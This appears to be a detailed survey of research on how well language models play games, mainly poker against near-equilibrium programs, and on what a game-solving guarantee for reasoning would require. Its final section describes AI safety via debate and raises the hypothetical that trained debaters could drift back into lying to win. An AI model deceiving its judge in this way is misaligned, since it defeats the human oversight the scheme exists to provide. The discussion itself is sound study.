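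Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, provide better evidence by using less familiar games in which each level has its own answer. In one game, two players each request between 50 and 70 points and receive what they request. A player gets 24 extra points for requesting exactly 2 less than the other, or 8 extra for requesting exactly 1 less. Level 0 requests 70, level 1 requests 68, level 2 requests 66, and level 10 requests 50. In another game, the answers for successive levels are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18 and so on, so a model can't succeed only by subtracting the same number each time.

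The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro on levels 1 to 10. They either described the opponent's level to the model or let it look up 30 of the opponent's past moves. The table gives the range of accuracy across the four models.

| Game | Opponent's level described | Only past moves available |
|---|---|---|
| Requests from 50 to 70 | 49–91% | 81–91% |
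| Five-player ring | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| Auction where every bidder pays | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Dividing 20 points | 49–88% | 1–3% |

When the models knew the opponent's level, they could carry out many steps of this reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest accuracy, but it was within one level of the right answer at least 91% of the time. Its individual best responses were usually correct, and its errors came from taking the wrong number of steps. This is consistent with the results in GENSTRAT, where the strongest models responded almost perfectly to a strategy they could read.

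The low scores with past moves partly reflect how the study defines a correct answer. The opponent's past moves varied randomly, but the study defined the correct answer as the best response to an opponent whose moves did not. In the game of dividing 20 points, a level-1 opponent should demand 19, so the study counts 18 as correct. By the study's formulas, however, this opponent demanded 19 only about 41% of the time. Against its actual play, a demand of 15 would have earned about 10.5 points on average, compared with 5.9 for 18. In the game with requests from 50 to 70, a level-1 opponent made the expected request about 96% of the time, which may help explain why accuracy was much higher there.

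*Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) questions whether models that learn from past rounds are reasoning about other players at all. In its game, 50 GPT-5 agents decide whether to pay for a shared project that becomes more valuable as more agents join. In equilibrium, each decision depends on the current price and not on the order of earlier prices. Three rounds of history brought the agents much closer to equilibrium when prices rose steadily. History helped much less in one sequence where prices jumped up and down, which suggests that the agents were partly following trends. But in another irregular sequence, with weak dependence between agents, it reduced the typical error from 17.2 participants to 3.3. History can also help an agent that reasons well, because the other agents are not playing the equilibrium.

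Even perfect level-k reasoning does not protect a player against every opponent. Requesting 50 is a level-10 player's best response to a level-9 player, but against a level-0 player it earns 50 points when another request would have earned 92. In matching pennies, each extra level only switches the answer between Heads and Tails, so the player is still as predictable as the revising matcher.

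## Whether models solve hidden-information situations in poker

A poker player's bets give away information about the player's own cards, so predicting an opponent's reasoning is not enough. If a language model re-solved as poker programs do, its reasoning should consider all the hands each player could hold, not just its own two cards, and its play with different hands should form one coherent strategy.

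### A match against a near-equilibrium program

In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had language models play two-player no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard AI. The program computes its strategy during the hand and approximates equilibrium play, which poker players call game-theory optimal (GTO). It beat Slumbot, the winner of the last Annual Computer Poker Competition, by 19.4 big blinds per hundred hands (bb/100). Strong professionals win around 5 bb/100. One bb/100 equals 10 mbb/hand, the unit used in the subgame-solving experiments.

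Each model played 5,000 hands and started every hand with 200 big blinds. It received a text description of the hand, had no tools, and returned an action with one or two sentences of reasoning. The table shows some of the results in big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100), before and after an adjustment for luck.

| Player | Chips won | Adjusted for luck |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −26.3 | −16.0 |
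| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | +29.1 | −17.8 |
| GPT-5.3, high reasoning | −22.2 | −18.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +20.9 | −20.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −12.5 | −22.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −44.7 | −30.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.4 | −30.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −53.2 | −41.4 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | −54.9 | −57.5 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −85.7 | −60.0 |
| Folding whenever possible | −63.1 | −64.6 |
| GPT-4 | −173.1 | −136.2 |
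| Random actions | −301.7 | −284.9 |

The order of the top five is uncertain because their standard deviations are about 3 to 5 bb/100. The improvement since GPT-4 is far larger than these deviations. GPT-4 lost about twice as much as a player who folds whenever possible, and GPT-5.3 lost a quarter as much.

Reasoning accounts for a good deal of the improvement. GPT-5.4 lost 57.5 bb/100 without it and 17.8 with it. Additional reasoning made little difference. Raising GPT-5.3's effort from high to extra high multiplied its cost by 3.6 and improved its result by 2.2 bb/100, which could be chance. Models clearly play poker better when they think before acting, as one would expect under Brown's broad definition of search, but these figures don't show what kind of thinking it is.

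### How the luck adjustment works

Going by chips alone, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 beat a superhuman program. Provost and colleagues corrected for luck with a method called AIVAT, first described in *AIVAT* (2016). AIVAT needs to know one player's full strategy, here that of GTO Wizard AI. GPT-5.4's result shows how the adjustment works:

1. **The opponent's hidden cards.** GPT-5.4 couldn't see its opponent's cards, so it would have acted the same way whatever they were. AIVAT therefore averages the result over all the hands that GTO Wizard AI could have held, weighted by how likely it was to bet as it did with each. This reduces GPT-5.4's winnings from 29.05 to 5.52 bb/100.
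2. **The deal.** A rough value function estimates how much better GPT-5.4's cards and the public cards were than average. They were worth 9.59 bb/100, which AIVAT subtracts.
3. **The opponent's random choices.** GTO Wizard AI mixes its actions, and the ones it happened to pick suited GPT-5.4. AIVAT subtracts another 13.77, which leaves −17.84.

The last two corrections compare what happened with a known average of what could have happened, so they average out to zero over many hands. The estimate is therefore unbiased even if the value function is poor, though a poor one removes less of the luck. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) found that AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 68% in a million hands of self-play. The number of hands needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, so about a tenth as many hands give the same precision. This can save a lot of time in matches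 against people. According to *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026), the Libratus match occupied four professionals from morning to evening for 20 days.

### Reasoning about one hand at a time

Some of the models' losses come from misreading their cards. GPT-5.3 misdescribed about 2% of its hands, usually by taking two cards of different suits for a suited pair, or the reverse. The mistake mostly happened before the flop and persisted through the hand. In all five examples that Provost and colleagues print, the second card is a spade, written with an "s", which is also poker shorthand for "suited", so the notation may cause some of the confusion. The error still affected the model's play. For example, GPT-5.3 raised with the ace of hearts and the six of spades partly for their "strong suited playability".

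Other mistakes were worse. GPT-4 reported five of a kind when the public cards included three fives. Claude Opus 4.6 once held a full house but described two different cards and concluded that it had no pair. Provost and colleagues think such errors explain only some of the gap to GTO Wizard AI.

They also charted what the models did with every starting hand in the same betting situation, which is close to the test for re-solving. When the opponent opened with a raise, GPT-5.3 re-raised with only the very best hands and called with almost all the others. An opponent facing a re-raise can therefore be fairly sure that GPT-5.3 has one of the best hands, and fold anything weaker. The models also mixed their actions much less than GTO Wizard AI did. In their explanations, they tried to find the most profitable action for the cards they held and did not seem to consider the range of hands either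 player might have.

This is reasonable but incomplete evidence that the models were not re-solving. In 5,000 hands, a player opens the betting with any particular suited hand only about eight times, so the charts show overall patterns better than exact frequencies. An explanation of one or two sentences may also omit earlier reasoning about ranges.

The models rarely mixed, but this may also reflect their instructions, which were to maximize expected value against a program that approximates an equilibrium. Mixing gains nothing against such an opponent, so a model that understood the game perfectly could still have chosen one action every time. The results therefore don't show that the models were unable to mix. However, the models in GENSTRAT's small games also tended to repeat one answer where the equilibrium strategy is mixed.

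*Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) suggests that this habit comes from the training data. Records of human play and commentary mostly show one action for each decision, so a model would naturally treat poker as predicting the best action.

### Two kinds of mistake

Provost and colleagues divide mistakes into two types. An expected-value mistake is taking an action that the equilibrium never uses and that loses money even to an opponent who doesn't adapt. A frequency mistake is taking an action that the equilibrium does use, but too often or too rarely.

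A simplified final bet shows the difference. Suppose a model is equally likely to hold a winning or a losing hand, and its opponent can't tell which it has. The model can check, in which case the better hand takes the pot, or bet an amount equal to the pot. If it bets, the opponent can call or fold. In equilibrium, the model bets every winning hand and half of its losing hands, and the opponent calls half the time. The table gives the model's average winnings as a multiple of the pot.

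| What the model bets | Equilibrium opponent | Opponent who adapts |
|---|---|---|
| All winning hands, half of losing hands | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| All winning hands, no losing hands | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Every hand | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| No hands | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Checking a winning hand is an expected-value mistake. It earns 1 pot, while betting earns 1.5 on average, so an opponent who plays the equilibrium profits from it immediately. Never bluffing is a frequency mistake, which costs nothing against the equilibrium opponent because bluffing and checking a losing hand both earn 0 on average. But an opponent who notices can fold to every bet and deny the model the extra money its winning hands should earn.

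The right number of bluffs depends on how often the model bets its winning hands, so the model can't work it out by reasoning about one hand at a time.

GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponents, so the match measures only expected-value mistakes, as Provost and colleagues acknowledge. A best response would win at least as much from GPT-5.3 as GTO Wizard AI did, so the estimated loss of 16.0 bb/100 is a lower limit on GPT-5.3's exploitability. The real figure could be far higher, because GTO Wizard AI does not exploit frequency mistakes. Provost and colleagues expect that language models are also highly exploitable, but they did not test this.

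### What models believe about hidden cards

Playing poker well depends partly on estimating what the opponent holds. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) tested this skill directly in *Instrumenting Failure*. They had three open-weight models with 12 to 14 billion parameters play five small games, including Kuhn poker and Leduc Hold'em. At each decision, they used a separate prompt to have the model estimate how likely each possible hidden state was.

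The researchers compared these answers with the equilibrium posterior, the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives if the opponent plays an equilibrium strategy. They measured the distance as the share of probability that the model would have to move to match the posterior. For example, if the opponent holds the king with probability ⅔ and the jack with probability ⅓, a model that calls them equally likely is off by ⅙, or about 0.17.

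The models' average distances were between 0.25 and 0.29. Treating every possibility as equally likely would have given a distance of about 0.35, while keeping the probabilities from before any betting would have given one between 0.17 and 0.23. On average, the models would therefore have done better to ignore everything the opponent did.

The models' actions also had little connection to their stated beliefs. An action was a best response to the model's stated belief 39% to 53% of the time, compared with 36% to 38% for a random choice. This is partly because the models often made the same choice regardless of the situation. When their actions did vary with the situation, agreement with their stated beliefs was 19 percentage points above chance for Qwen2.5-14B and 17 points above for Mistral-Nemo, but 4 points below for OLMo-2-13B.

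The prompt asking for beliefs described the opponent as unexploitable, but the prompt asking for an action did not, which may explain some of the mismatch. Kingston and colleagues tested no reasoning models, so their results don't show how well the strongest models estimate a range.

### Helping a model with expert rules

A model can lose at poker because it doesn't know the right principles or because it fails to apply them. Li, Wang and Huang (2026), in *PokerSkill*, argue that the second problem is a major one. A model may be able to explain pot odds (the price of a call compared with the size of the pot) and still let the wrong principle decide a particular hand. They built a system that does part of this work for the model:

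1. An ordinary program reads the cards and the betting, then labels the situation, for example as top pair on a board with few possible straights or flushes.
2. It retrieves the matching advice from a library written by expert players, which covers 23 classes of hand and about 60 betting patterns. Before the flop, the advice includes how often to raise, call or fold each hand.
3. It calculates how much more betting the hand can support. In an ordinary pot, top pair with the best possible side card starts with 3 points for attacking and 4 for defending, and larger bets use up more points.
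4. The language model chooses from the actions that remain.

Li and colleagues tested the system against GTO Wizard AI over at least 5,000 hands for each player. They also tested the rules without a language model by always taking the first action on the list. The table gives the results in bb/100.

| Player | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra high reasoning | −13.2 | −5.7 |
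| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | −8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 | −8.7 |
| No language model | – | −13.2 |

GPT-5.5 alone and the rules alone lost the same amount, while the combination lost less than half as much. The model must therefore add something when it chooses among reasonable actions, but lack something that the rules provide. The improvement for Claude Opus 4.7 is less certain than the others. Its result with the rules has a margin of ±6.4, which the paper calls a standard error in one place and a 95% interval in another.

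It is harder to say what the model lacks, because the rules correct misread cards, supply frequencies for play before the flop, and remove bad options all at once. A test in which the program only described the cards correctly would show how much each part contributes. The experts also drew on years of studying solvers, so some of the equilibrium knowledge came from outside the model even though no solver ran during play.

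Even with this help, the system does not re-solve. Its advice sometimes describes the opponent's range in words, for instance that a player who has only called on the flop and turn probably doesn't hold a very strong hand. But after the flop, the system calculates no probabilities for either player's hands, and its advice applies only to the hand the model holds. Li and colleagues therefore show that good rules of thumb can prevent most of the expected-value mistakes that GTO Wizard AI would punish. An opponent who studied the published rules might find frequency mistakes that could not have shown up in this match.

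### Letting a solver do the work

Another approach is to give the model a program that can solve the game. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) first examined how eight language models played without such a program in Leduc Hold'em and limit hold'em, where the rules fix the bet sizes. In each match, the models played 50 deals from both seats. Programs trained with versions of CFR beat all eight models in both games, though some models beat programs trained by other methods.

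The researchers found three weaknesses in the reasoning:

- **Rules of thumb:** the models relied on impressions of a hand instead of calculating.
- **Factual errors:** GPT-4o called a king and a ten of different suits a weak hand and preferred to fold it, though it wins about 60% of the time.
- **A gap between reasoning and action:** Qwen2.5-3B reasoned that it should fold a ten and a three, then raised.

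GPT-4.1-mini graded 20 traces from each of five models on a scale from 0 to 2. In Leduc, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 1.80 for game-theoretic reasoning, 1.56 for factual accuracy and 1.85 for acting on its reasoning. Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.53, 0.18 and 1.53. By these grades, both models were worse at getting the facts right than at acting on their reasoning.

Dai and colleagues then tried to correct these weaknesses in Qwen2.5-7B. They fine-tuned it on about 5,000 explanations in a professional style, each paired with an action from a solver, then trained it by reinforcement learning with rewards based on CFR regrets. In Leduc, the model's score for game-theoretic reasoning rose from 0.95 to 1.93, above o4-mini's, but its factual accuracy rose only from 0.86 to 1.06.

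The researchers' final system, ToolPoker, trains the same model to call a solver during its reasoning. The solver returns an action and supporting figures such as ranges and the chance of winning. The table gives net chips won over 100 games, which are not comparable with the bb/100 results above.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Leduc, against CFR+ | Limit hold'em, against Deep CFR |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −68.5 | −101.0 |
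| Trained on explanations and regrets | −34.0 | −70.2 |
| Trained to call a solver (ToolPoker) | −3.0 | −5.0 |

With so few games, losses of 3 and 5 chips are hard to distinguish from breaking even. A small language model can therefore play close to a solver's level if it has a solver to consult. Its trace contains the ranges and the equilibrium action that re-solving requires, but a separate program calculates them. Training on explanations taught the model to use the vocabulary of game theory far better than it taught the model to do the calculations.

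All the models that Dai and colleagues tested are small or old by the standards of late 2026. GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 probably make fewer factual errors, but the misread hands show that such errors still occur.

### Why tournaments between models cannot settle this

Many more results come from matches between language models. In February 2026, Google DeepMind and Kaggle added poker to Game Arena, a public platform for such matches. In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026) presented poker as a test of whether models can infer their opponents' hands and adapt to their styles.

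*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a tournament of 900,000 hands between ten models, in which each pair played the same deals from both seats. GPT-5.2 won 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands, o3 won 29.7 and Grok 4 won 27.1. GPT-5 mini came last, losing 94.9.

Models in a tournament win chips from each other. GPT-5 mini's losses equaled about two-thirds of what the six winning models gained, so removing this weak player could have changed the results considerably. Grok 4 won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents.

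Grok 4's third place is also little evidence of how it fares against equilibrium play. It lost 60.0 bb/100 to GTO Wizard AI, twice as much as Gemini 3 Pro, which finished the tournament with a loss. Different conditions may explain some of this reversal. In Game Arena, players had 100 big blinds instead of 200, remembered up to 100 hands, and saw each other's cards after every hand, all of which could help a model that adapts well. But even under identical conditions, a tournament would be a poor measure of play against an equilibrium strategy, because it rewards taking chips from whichever opponents enter. A model could win by exploiting their mistakes while making predictable mistakes that none of them punishes.

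*Poker Arena* seats seven models at one table, where an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees a player anything. Claude Opus 4.6 won by far the most chips but ranked fifth on the average of the study's nine skill scores.

### Where things stood in December 2026

A later set of Game Arena results includes the newest models. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) rated 28 models at two-player no-limit hold'em, with the weakest model set to 0. GPT-6 Astra was rated 439, GPT-5.6 Sol 417, GPT-5.5 412 and Claude Fable 5.1 379. GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.5 gives it an expected score of about 54% in a match between them. The ratings count only wins, draws and losses, not how many chips changed hands. No point on the scale represents equilibrium play, so the ratings don't measure how far any model is from it.

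GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 bb/100 to GTO Wizard AI without the expert rules, which allows a rough comparison with the other results. If the ratings carried over, GPT-6 Astra would lose slightly less, but Grok 4's results are a reason not to rely on this estimate.

The newest models tested in the studies that used GTO Wizard AI were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and every model in those studies lost. The closest evidence on equilibrium play by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 comes from GENSTRAT, whose solved games are far smaller than hold'em. None of these studies measured how much an adaptive opponent could win from a language model in full-size poker.

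## What would have to be true for reasoning to carry a game-solving guarantee

A game-solving guarantee for a language model would be a proven limit, ε, on how far any opponent could push its average result below the equilibrium value. The safety theorem for subgame solving gives poker programs such a limit relative to a blueprint, and DeepStack's theorem gives one without a blueprint. A reasoning trace would have to meet similar conditions to provide such a limit. A model could also play well by remembering an equilibrium, without needing ranges or value estimates, but then its reasoning couldn't be used to prove anything about its play.

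### What each decision requires

The model must know the correct state of the game. A poker program stores the cards and bets as data, while a language model has to read them from text and track them accurately through a long trace. The misread cards in the GTO Wizard match show how much a small error rate matters to a proof. GPT-5.3 misdescribed about 2% of its hands, and each player started with 200 big blinds. If nothing is known about how the model plays after a mistake, in the worst case it loses all 200 each time, an average loss of 0.02 × 200 = 4 big blinds per hand. Folding every hand loses only 0.75. The actual loss is surely far smaller, but to keep the worst case below 1 big blind per hundred hands, the model would have to misread fewer than one hand in 20,000. Current models don't meet this condition alone, though an ordinary program could track the state for them.

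Ranges for both players are harder to supply from outside, because the model's own range depends on its own strategy. On the flop in hold'em, each range has 1,176 entries. At roughly five tokens per entry, writing out both takes nearly 12,000 tokens, and a thousand rounds of CFR would take about 12 million. Grouping similar hands would shorten the text but lose accuracy. In one of GENSTRAT's three-card games, two models worked out a strategy that covered every card the opponent could hold. In full-size poker, the models' short explanations dealt mainly with their own cards, so the only evidence of models meeting this condition comes from very small games.

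Safe solving must also account for what the opponent could have earned outside the subgame. DeepStack stores one value for each hand the opponent might hold, and Moravčík and colleagues proved that these values need not be exact. Each must be at least as much as the opponent can now get with that hand, and no more than it could have got by playing differently earlier. A language model might make cautious estimates within those limits even if it couldn't calculate exact values. To do so, it would have to consider choices the opponent has already passed up. The studies of traces show no sign of this, and in four-in-a-row the models wrote no reply to most of their own candidate moves.

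When the equilibrium mixes actions, the model must choose each action with the right probability. Language models can randomize because they normally sample their tokens, but in GENSTRAT the strongest model rarely varied its answer when it should have. Developers could have the model state the probabilities and let a program draw the action. The guarantee would then depend on those probabilities being right, and nobody has shown that they are for a large game.

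Reasoning that stops before the end of the game can carry a guarantee only if the error in its value estimates is limited. DeepStack's theorem requires that limit to hold at every position the search might evaluate, because an opponent can steer play towards the worst errors. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates the danger with a Go program modelled on AlphaZero. The program's network won every game against two established Go programs, even without search. An opponent trained against it still learned to beat it, by filling the board until the program passed in a position that the scoring rules counted as a loss. The network had rated such positions as certain wins. In one case, further search lowered the estimate to 0.23, but the program still passed. GPT-5's good predictions of game outcomes, in the study by Collins and colleagues, are therefore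 not enough for a guarantee, because they show only that its average error is small and the guarantee depends on its largest error.

Finally, error must fall at a known rate as the number of tokens grows. CFR's worst-case error halves when the number of rounds quadruples, but for reasoning tokens we have only measured curves of performance. Raising GPT-5.3's reasoning effort against GTO Wizard AI multiplied its cost by 3.6. At CFR's rate, its loss would have fallen from 18.2 big blinds per hundred hands to 9.6, but it fell only to 16.0. The comparison is rough because loss to one opponent does not measure exploitability. Even a regular curve would describe only results against the opponents tested.

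### Consistency across separate calls

A model could meet all these conditions at each decision and still lose badly if its decisions were inconsistent with one another. *Sound Algorithms in Imperfect Information Games* (Šustr, Schmid and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem for programs that compute their strategy during play. It calls such a program ε-sound if its expected average result, over any number of games and against any opponent, is at least as good as that of a fixed strategy within ε of equilibrium. A weaker condition, (k, ε)-soundness, requires this only for runs of at least k games.

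The game Coordinated Matching Pennies illustrates the problem. The first player secretly chooses Heads or Tails. Chance then puts the second player in situation 1 or situation 2 with equal probability, and the second player names Heads or Tails. The first player wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. The situation doesn't affect the payoffs, so the second player only has to name Heads half the time overall. It can name Heads in situation 1 and Tails in situation 2, or do the reverse, or mix equally in both.

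Suppose a language model plays second and reasons from scratch each time. In situation 1, it finds the equilibrium "Heads in situation 1, Tails in situation 2" and names Heads. In situation 2, it finds the equilibrium "Tails in situation 1, Heads in situation 2" and names Heads again. Each trace contains a correct equilibrium, but the model always names Heads, so it loses every game to an opponent who expects that.

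Šustr and colleagues distinguish three levels of consistency:

| Level | What the program's decisions must match | Guarantee in hidden-information games |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Each decision matches some equilibrium, perhaps a different one each time | None |
| Global | All decisions made so far match one equilibrium, which may depend on how play has gone | The average result approaches the equilibrium value over many games |
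| Strong global | All decisions match one equilibrium fixed before play begins | Holds from the first game |

The language model in the example has only local consistency. A program that named Heads in whichever situation came up first, then remembered to name Tails in the other, would have global consistency. An opponent could still win the first game for certain by choosing Heads. Šustr and colleagues proved that the average shortfall after k games is at most

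ε + (number of the player's information sets × Δ) / k

where Δ is the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs. Here ε is 0, there are two information sets and Δ is 2, so the shortfall after 100 games is at most 0.04 per game.

According to Šustr and colleagues, DeepStack and Libratus have strong global consistency because safe re-solving continues a single equilibrium throughout the game. An earlier search method, Online Outcome Sampling, has only local consistency, although researchers had considered it sound. In a test designed to expose the problem, it computed a strategy for each of two situations, and each strategy had an exploitability of about 0.001. The strategy it would actually play, which takes one decision from each of these, had an exploitability of 0.17 even after a million iterations.

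For a language model, the relevant strategy is an average over all the traces it might write:

probability of an action = sum over traces of (probability of the trace × probability of the action after that trace)

An opponent can exploit only the model's average play across traces, because it cannot know which trace the model will sample. The model can mix correctly even if every trace ends in a definite action, for example if 9 in 13 of its traces with a jack end in a bluff. One excellent trace therefore provides little evidence about exploitability. If the model may see the same situation in several wordings, the average must cover those too.

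When a model keeps its reasoning from one decision to the next, the average also needs weights. Suppose that in half of its traces a model plans to bluff twice and always makes both bets. In the other half, it makes the first bet one time in three and never makes the second. Three-quarters of the hands with a first bet then come from the traces with the plan to bluff twice, so the model follows a first bet with a second 75% of the time, not the 50% that an unweighted average would give. Šustr and colleagues therefore weight each possible state of a program by how likely it was to bring the player to that decision.

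A model that starts every game with an empty context has a fixed strategy in this sense, though not necessarily a good one. If the model keeps notes between games, its strategy isn't fixed, because its play depends on earlier games. Measuring its worst case may then require computing a best response to a whole series of games, which *Search in Imperfect Information Games* points out can be exponentially large.

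### What a transformer can compute by reasoning

Complexity theory can show whether a transformer could carry out such calculations at all. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, compared transformers with Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. For an input of length n and t(n) reasoning tokens, they proved that

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²)

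where the right-hand side leaves out logarithmic factors. TIME stands for the yes-or-no problems that a Turing machine can solve in that many steps, and CoT for those that some transformer can solve with that many reasoning tokens. A transformer can therefore imitate a Turing machine at a cost of one token per step, while a Turing machine can imitate the transformer in roughly the square of that number.

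| Number of reasoning tokens | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, a small class that shallow parallel circuits can solve |
| Logarithmic in n | At most the problems that a computer can solve with logarithmic memory |
| Proportional to n | Everything that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can solve, and some harder problems |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly P, the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

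Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that, for any reasonable budget of at least n tokens, raising the budget to the power 1.01 lets transformers solve some problems they couldn't solve before. But those problems need not include any particular game.

These results show what a model could do with suitable weights. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions use idealised attention, a slightly modified architecture and numerical precision that grows with the length of the text. Training may never find such weights. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) concludes that rewarding correct answers produces step-by-step reasoning only with the right training data. The results also describe only how the number of tokens must grow with the size of the problem, so, as *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) points out, they don't show what a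 finite model does at a particular size.

For small games, the theory puts no obstacle in the way. A computer can solve a two-player zero-sum game in time polynomial in the size of its tree, so a transformer could do so in a polynomial number of tokens. But the tree usually grows exponentially with the length of the game. To study this, researchers generalize board games to boards of any size and ask how hard it is to tell who wins from a given position. Bläser and Czerner (2026), in *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History*, review the known results and add one for Go:

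| Generalized game | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Hex, Othello | PSPACE-complete |
| Chess or checkers, with a draw after polynomially many moves without progress | PSPACE-complete |
| Chess or checkers without that limit, and Go under Japanese rules | EXP-complete |
| Chess or checkers, if no position may repeat | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Go under Chinese rules, given a compact description of all past positions | EXPSPACE-complete |

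PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory, EXP contains those it can solve in exponential time, and EXPSPACE contains those it can solve with exponential memory. "Complete" problems are the hardest in their class. A ban on repeating positions keeps the game finite but makes it harder to analyse, because the players must take the whole history into account. The exact complexity of Go under Chinese rules without that history is still unknown.

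EXP-complete problems are provably outside P, so by Merrill and Sabharwal's result, no transformer of the kind they studied can use polynomially many tokens to determine the winner from every position in generalized chess without the draw limit. The same holds for the PSPACE-complete games on the standard assumption that P and PSPACE differ. These limits concern perfect analysis across all board sizes, so they don't rule out perfect play on an ordinary 8 × 8 board or an approximate guarantee like DeepStack's.

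### Proving, measuring or calling a solver

Proving the guarantee for the reasoning itself would require the model to write its calculation in an exact format, such as the regrets from each round of CFR, because a remark like "they probably have a strong hand" is too vague to use in a proof. A program would then check every line and draw the action from the final result, which would also remove the gap that Chen and colleagues found between written trees and chosen moves. The written calculation could be very long. In the hidden version of the small two-move game, 10,000 rounds of CFR at 50 tokens each would take half a million tokens, though a few lines of algebra solve the game exactly.

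In a small game, it is easier to let the model find a strategy by any means and then measure its exploitability. Timbers and colleagues report that an exact best response in Leduc Hold'em takes about 30 microseconds to compute once the strategy is in a table. Filling in the table for a language model would take much longer, because sampling 100 traces at each of the 936 information sets requires 93,600 calls. As long as the model and its prompts stayed the same, the measured exploitability would be a limit on the model's losses, apart from sampling error.

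In a large game, researchers can only approximate the best response. Local best response, the method used to test DeepStack, infers the opponent's range from its action probabilities by Bayes' rule. According to *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016), it then looks one action ahead and assumes both players will check for the rest of the hand. Timbers and colleagues instead trained a neural network with tree search to exploit the target. The amount either method wins is a lower bound on exploitability, because a better attacker might win more.

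The gap can be large. Timbers and colleagues compared a trained attacker with local best response on simple strategies in a version of no-limit hold'em with few bet sizes, where they knew the true exploitability. Against a player who always calls, the trained attacker found 69% of the possible winnings and local best response found 99%. Against a player who acts at random, the trained attacker found 99% and local best response 65%. In chess, the trained attacker learned to beat an early version of an AlphaZero-style program but none of the later versions. Timbers and colleagues think this was because it never won a game to learn from. Its failure is therefore weak evidence that the later versions could not be exploited.

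Both methods also need the target's action probabilities for every hand it could hold. Before the flop in hold'em, an attacker who knows its own two cards must consider 1,225 possible hands for its opponent. At 100 traces per hand, estimating a language model's probabilities at a single decision would take 122,500 calls, more than all of Leduc Hold'em would take, and each estimate could still easily be off by five percentage points.

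The third route is to have the model call a solver, as ToolPoker does. The solver's guarantee covers the model's play only if the model describes the game correctly, calls the solver at every decision, keeps the ranges and opponent values from one call to the next, and plays the action the solver draws. If an ordinary program does all of this, the guarantee holds, but the language model's reasoning contributes nothing to it. This is the most practical of the three routes for games with exact rules and a suitable solver, but it helps little where nobody can write down the possible actions and payoffs.

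### More players and other payoffs

All three routes depend on the game being two-player and zero-sum. Suppose three players each choose Heads or Tails. If all three match, nobody wins anything. Otherwise, the odd one out gives 1 point to each of the others. All three choosing at random is an equilibrium, and so is all three choosing Heads. Everyone averages zero in both. But if one player chooses at random while the others always choose Heads, that player is the odd one out half the time and loses 1 point per game on average, even though all three are playing equilibrium strategies, because those strategies come from different equilibria. No strategy for a single player guarantees an average loss smaller than 1 point.

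Payoffs that don't add up to zero cause a similar problem with only two players. If two drivers must choose the same side of the road, "both left" and "both right" are equilibria, but a driver who follows the first will crash into one who follows the second. Neither driver can work out which side the other will choose through better reasoning about the rules alone.

Minimizing regret also guarantees less outside two-player zero-sum games. Within them, it leads towards a Nash equilibrium, and *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) applies this result to debates between language models. In other games, low regret ensures only that a player did about as well as its best fixed choice would have done against the others' actual play, which may be a poor result.

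### Guarantees for AI debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a two-player zero-sum game for supervising AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly. Two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, then a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which would make honesty the best strategy.

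Suppose one debater states how many primes are below a very large number. The judge can't count them, but the other debater can ask for the count in each half of the range and point to the half where it thinks the count is wrong. They keep halving the range until one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. If the original count was wrong, a perfect opponent can always trace the error to a single number that the judge can check.

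Irving and colleagues proved that, with a suitable polynomial-time judge, optimal play in a polynomially long debate gives the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally, and that the judge makes no mistakes. It was an open question whether nearly optimal play would also be honest, and whether training would find such play. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest and forget how to expose lies, so that one can start lying again and win.

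In their experiment, two debaters revealed pixels from an image of a handwritten digit to a judge that could see nothing else. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The debaters chose their pixels by Monte Carlo tree search with 10,000 simulated continuations per move, so the experiment cannot show whether debaters who reason in prose would play well enough.

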